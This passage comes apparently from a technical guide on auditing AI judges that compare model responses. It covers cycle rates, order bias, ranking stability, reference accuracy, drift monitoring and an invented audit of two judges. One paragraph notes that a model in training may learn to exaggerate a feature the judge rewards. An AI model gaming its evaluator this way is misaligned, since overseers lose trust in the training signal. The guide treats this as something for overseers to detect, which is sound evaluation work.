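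Prediction sets are more useful for comparing criteria. They contained on average about 3 scores for relevance and 3.9 for coherence, but about 4.9 for fluency and consistency, which excludes almost nothing. Gupta and Kumar say that both of their checks show the criterion matters more than the judge. The cycle rates don't support this well, because they vary more between judges than between criteria. The averages for each criterion range from 2.1 percent for relevance to 2.9 percent for fluency, while the averages for each judge range from 1.6 percent for Llama to 3.5 percent for Mistral.

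### What to report

An audit report should let a reader compare the judge with chance, with other judges and with its own past:

- **Loops.** Give the cycle rate r with the number of prompts and of responses per prompt, and show how r varies between prompts. Put ζ beside its coin-flip average, which is 0.375 for six responses.
- **Uncertainty.** Give a range for r that comes from resampling prompts.
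- **Order.** Give order-swap disagreement beside the disagreement between repeats in the same order.
- **Stability.** Give Kendall's τ between the rankings from separate runs, with as many comparisons per item as the pipeline uses.
- **Accuracy.** Give the share of reference verdicts that the judge matches, separately for each kind of pair, and explain how ties count.
- **Settings.** Name the model version, prompt and temperature, and say how many answers the software couldn't read and what it did with them.

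To get the range for r, an overseer can draw as many prompts as the audit used, at random and with replacement, and average their cycle rates. After several thousand repeats, the range is the middle 95 percent of the averages. Each draw has to keep all the verdicts on a prompt together because they depend on one another, as *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) explains for repeated observations of one item. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked only four models, from six comparisons on each of 200 topics, but resampling whole topics instead of single comparisons still made the ranges for the models' strengths 11 to 27 percent wider.

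Ties can distort accuracy figures. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance, and warn that 85 percent raw agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a κ of only about 0.48. But if three labels were equally common, 85 percent agreement would give a κ of 0.78. Ties probably explain most of the gap, since the raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties and κ apparently includes them.

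A judge's unreadable verdicts can look like bias. In an experiment with debating judges, Yang and colleagues found that their software had recorded a win for the first response whenever it couldn't read an opening verdict. They had not logged how often this happened, so they could not separate its effect from the debate's.

### When the cycle rate changes

A cycle rate can rise even if the judge hasn't changed. As a model improves in training, its weakest responses often improve most, so the responses the judge compares become closer in quality. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that in a model trained on its own judgments, the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds.

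Responses that are closer in quality produce more loops, both under the Bradley-Terry model and in Xu and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo results. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a small Qwen3 judge departed from a single ranking about three times as much on a hard set of questions as on an easy one, at every temperature tested.

The fixed set helps show whether the responses or the judging setup changed, because its responses stay the same. If r rises on fresh responses but not on the fixed set, the responses have changed. The judge is no worse than before, but its verdicts on the current responses are probably worse, so the pipeline may need more comparisons per response. If r rises on both, the judge, its prompt or its settings have changed.

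A fall in r needs as much attention as a rise. An updated judge may follow a simpler rule, such as choosing the longer response, which lowers r on both sets. The reference pairs will reveal this if they include cases where that rule fails. A fall on fresh responses alone may mean the model in training has learned to exaggerate a feature the judge rewards, which makes the comparisons easier but not more accurate.

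A judge accessed through an online service can change without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a monitor that has the judge re-score items from a fixed, human-labeled set while it scores a product's new output. With a set of 200 items and one re-scored for every five new ones, the monitor detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With a set of 50 items and one re-scored for every 20 new ones, it detected the change in 7 percent of runs. In a simulation where the judge had become harsher, the monitor with the smaller set wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

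An overseer needs more fixed items to detect smaller changes. Sunkavalli caught four of five version changes with 20 essays, but would have needed about 100 to catch the smallest. Both studies used scores, but a pairwise judge that becomes equally harsh towards every response may not change any verdicts, so its overseer should look for changed winners instead.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, repeated on 20 independent occasions, has a 64 percent chance of giving at least one false alarm. Li found that a common test, repeated after every new observation, gave a false alarm in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed. Li's alternative keeps a running score of the evidence that the judge has moved away from its original gap to the human labels. If the judge hasn't moved, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that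 it ever grows tenfold is at most 10 percent. The overseer can therefore check the score after every item and raise an alarm only if it has grown tenfold.

### A worked audit of two invented judges

In this invented example, an overseer wants to choose one of two judges, P and Q, to compare responses from a model in training. The audit uses 50 prompts with six responses each, three runs in both orders, and 200 reference pairs. The longer response is better in half of the reference pairs, and the shorter one is better in the other half.

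| Reading | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate r (range from resampling prompts) | 8% (6 to 10%) | 2% (1 to 3%) |
| ζ (coin flips: 0.375) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Winner changes, same order repeated | 22% | 6% |
| Winner changes, order swapped | 25% | 8% |
| τ between runs | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy, better response is longer | 82 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Accuracy, better response is shorter | 76 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
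| Accuracy on all reference pairs | 79% | 57% |

Judge Q scores better than judge P on every measure that doesn't use reference verdicts. The accuracy formula would give 98 percent for Q and 91 percent for P. The reference pairs show that Q mostly picks the longer response. In a random sample where the longer response was better three quarters of the time, Q would have scored 75 percent and P 80 or 81, a difference that 200 pairs can't reliably detect.

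The overseer rejects Q because more repeats would only make its preference for length steadier. P is noisy but tracks quality in both kinds of pair. Swapping the order of the responses changes only slightly more of P's verdicts than repeating the question does, so position bias is a minor problem. The overseer uses P to rank responses by their average result over several comparisons, but does not use single verdicts on close pairs as training labels.

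Three months later, P's cycle rate is 14 percent on fresh responses but still 8 percent on the fixed set. Its accuracy on the reference pairs is 78 percent, a change well within the standard error of about 3 points. The fresh responses have probably become closer in quality, so the overseer keeps P and pays for more comparisons per response.

### From readings to actions

There is no general cut-off between few loops and many, so the overseer can compare a judge with other judges on the same responses, or with its own earlier results on the fixed set. What counts as high accuracy depends on how the pipeline will use the verdicts.

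| Loops | Stability | Reference accuracy | What the overseer may conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | High | High | The judge works on the kinds of pair tested | Use it, and repeat the audit on a schedule |
| Few | High | Low | It steadily follows a wrong rule | Reject it, or find the rule and change the prompt |
| Few | Low | High | The ranking rests on too few comparisons, or a setting differs between runs | Check the settings, then add comparisons |
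| Few | Low | Low | It may follow an arbitrary order that changes with each run | Check the order of presentation and the software, and don't use the verdicts |
| Many | High | High | Many responses are close, or the judge's criteria shift between pairs | Use averaged rankings, and test one criterion at a time |
| Many | High | Low | It has a bias that depends on the opponent or the position | Look at swapped orders and at the loops that recur |
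| Many | Low | High | It is noisy on close responses | Average more comparisons, and leave close pairs out of the training labels |
| Many | Low | Low | It is close to guessing, or the task is unclear | Change the judge or rewrite the question |
| Any | Any | Not measured | Only how consistent and stable the judge is | Collect reference verdicts before relying on it |
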